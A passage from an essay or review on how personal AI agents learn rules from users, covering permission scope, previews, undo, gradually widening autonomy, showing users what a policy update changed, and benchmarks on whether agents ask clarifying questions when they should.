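| Permission | File without asking, but ask before submitting a claim |

The "otherwise" line states what people often leave out when they describe a rule. The "evidence" line keeps details that a summary tends to lose, and would let the user see how little evidence the agent had. Putting permission on its own line makes it harder for the agent to treat approval for one kind of action as approval for another.

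Writing down a rule's scope doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within it. Stephan and colleagues found that a model whose prompt contained feedback with a clear limit still changed its answers outside that limit. Ordinary software can enforce some lines of the entry. For example, it can check the sender against a list of taxi companies and block the move if there is no match, whatever the language model suggests. "Personal rides" is harder to enforce because the model has to judge whether a ride was personal, and the receipt may not show it.

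In *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration in GUI-Based Interactive Task Learning Agents*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty after five years of work on SUGILITE, the system behind PUMICE and APPINITE. Users often explain a condition in terms the agent can't check, such as defining "hot" as "when I'm sweating". To solve this, they steer users towards information that appears in some app, such as the temperature.

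Rewriting a rule in terms the agent can check makes it easier to run but can change what it means. The user might replace "leave out personal rides" with "leave out rides at weekends", which the agent can check from the date. The agent would then leave out her Saturday visit to a client and include her Tuesday trip to the dentist. Checking each ride against the client meetings in her calendar would come closer to what she means, but the agent would need access to the calendar.

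### Previewing, undoing and widening permission

A user who can't judge a rule from its text may still be able to judge it from a preview of what it would do. FlashProg's count of added and removed highlights would work well for mail. In the earlier example, "that company" would file 10 existing messages, "all taxis" 40 and "all receipts" 200. Someone who expected about 40 would notice that 200 was too many, and the preview could list a few of the extra 160. But a preview on old mail can't show her how the rule would treat a kind of receipt that has never arrived.

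An undo button is useful because it reduces the harm a mistake does. Suppose it cuts the time lost to a wrong filing from 9 minutes to half a minute. If there is a 0.41 chance that the receipt belongs, filing it then loses 0.295 minutes on average, slightly less than asking would take. But the user has to notice the mistake. If she misses half of them, the average loss rises to 2.8 minutes, and the agent should ask. An undo button also doesn't reduce the harm from an email that the agent can't recall.

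The agent should also revise its rule when the user undoes one of its actions. If it only moves the lunch receipt back to the inbox, the rule stays as broad as before, and the agent will misfile the next one. PUMICE lets the user return to an earlier point in the conversation, which also reverses the mistaken lesson. Participants used this mainly when the software had misheard or misunderstood them.

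LookOut let the user preview its actions and give it more independence gradually. In manual mode, it acted only when she clicked its icon. She could also have it put a red tick on the icon whenever it would have acted by itself, and hover over the icon to see what it would have done. The ticks let her check how often its decisions were right before she switched to automated mode, where it acted by itself if it was confident enough.

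With the costs above, the agent should file without asking only if it is right at least 29 times out of 30. If every level of accuracy is equally likely at the start, an agent that has been right n times in a row has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being right next time, which reaches 29/30 after 28 correct predictions. Someone who takes one taxi a week would have to watch the agent for more than six months before letting it file without asking.

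Those 28 predictions would provide very little evidence about hotel receipts. Switching the whole agent from "ask" to "act" at once would itself over-generalise her approval, so permission should widen one kind of action at a time. This is slow for rare tasks, and the agent may have to keep asking about the tax payment indefinitely, though that would bother her only once a year.

### Showing what an update changed

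A correction may fix one case while spoiling others. Suppose the user moves a lunch receipt out of "Travel", and the agent learns to file only the original taxi company's receipts there. If the agent shows her how it will now handle lunch receipts, she will be satisfied. If it also showed her how it will handle a receipt from another taxi company, she would see that it now under-generalises.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested which kind of example best helps people judge an update. Their participants trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The participants knew that the agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

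In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The software then chose a new version of the agent from a set trained in advance, picking the one that agreed most with all the corrections so far. The researchers had told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. They recruited 308 people, analysed the results of 280, and divided them into four groups:

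| Group | People | What they saw after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same context | 62 | Old and new agents on the grid where they had given corrections |
| Random context | 76 | Old and new agents on a grid picked at random |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Old and new agents on the grid where their scores differed most |

Everyone outside the control group then accepted or rejected the update. The researchers judged whether each choice was good by comparing the agents' average scores on 18 different grids.

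The salient-contrast group chose the better agent most often, and its advantage was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, 72.7% of its choices were correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-context group, which saw only the familiar grid and did worse than chance. An update can look like an improvement on the grid where someone gave corrections and still make the agent worse elsewhere. In the control group, which had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the agent on the familiar grid but only 65% improved its average score.

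The familiar grid had some advantages. When an update helped, the same-context group judged its effect on that grid more accurately, making 89.8% of choices correctly, compared with 77.7% for the other group. It also rated its demonstrations higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55). So the demonstrations that people rated higher on this point were worse at protecting them from a harmful update. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both kinds.

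After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. In the salient-contrast group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't, as we would expect if their trust was well calibrated. The other groups showed no such difference. The salient-contrast group also relied on the agent more often than the random-context group did, but its smaller lead over the other two groups could be due to chance.

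The evidence is therefore strongest for spotting harmful updates and weaker for calibrating trust. The researchers measured reliance only once, at the end, so the study can't show how trust changed after a particular good or bad update.

A personal agent would have trouble copying the method exactly, because the researchers used the true value of every ball to find the grid with the largest difference in score, while a personal agent is still learning what its user values. But it can find cases where its old and new rules act differently without knowing which is right. It could run both rules on last month's mail and show the user the receipts that they would file differently. She would then judge which result is right, as in FlashProg's questions, although she might skip the review if it appeared after every small correction.

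### Do current agents ask when they should?

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether phone agents ask questions only when they need to. It gives them requests with missing details, some of which are in the user's history and others known only to the user. A question is unnecessary if the history already answers it. Earlier benchmarks such as Ask-before-Plan also penalised unnecessary questions, but they had no user histories for agents to check.

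This distinction is harder to draw when a preference may not apply. If a user has a history of taking direct flights for work, an agent may infer that they want one for a family holiday too. A benchmark that treats the holiday preference as available from the history will penalise the agent for asking about it, even though asking could prevent over-generalisation.

Users also differ in how they want an agent to behave, and an agent can't easily guess their preferences. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether agents remember them. Without memory, the agent correctly picked the user's preference about its actions in only 40.3% of the final tests.

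*PairPref*, with its paired situations, comes closer to testing over-generalisation, but Lu and colleagues didn't include a clarifying question among the four prepared replies. One reply follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated request. With a fifth reply that asked the user, the test could measure whether a model checks when it should.

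Suppose that, in the receipt example, using a preference where it doesn't fit wastes 9 minutes, failing to use it where it does wastes 1, and asking takes 0.3. If the preference fits in half the cases, an agent that always used it would lose an average of 4.5 minutes per case, one that never used it 0.5, and one that always asked 0.3. Claude Opus 5 chose the preference in 76.4% of the situations where it fitted and 11.5% of those where it didn't, so it would lose about 0.64 minutes per case. By this rough measure it would do better to ask every time, and the other seven models would lose even more time than it does. The comparison assumes that the user reads every question and that mistakes waste a lot of time. Asking every time would make little sense for coffee advice, because bad advice there is easy to ignore.
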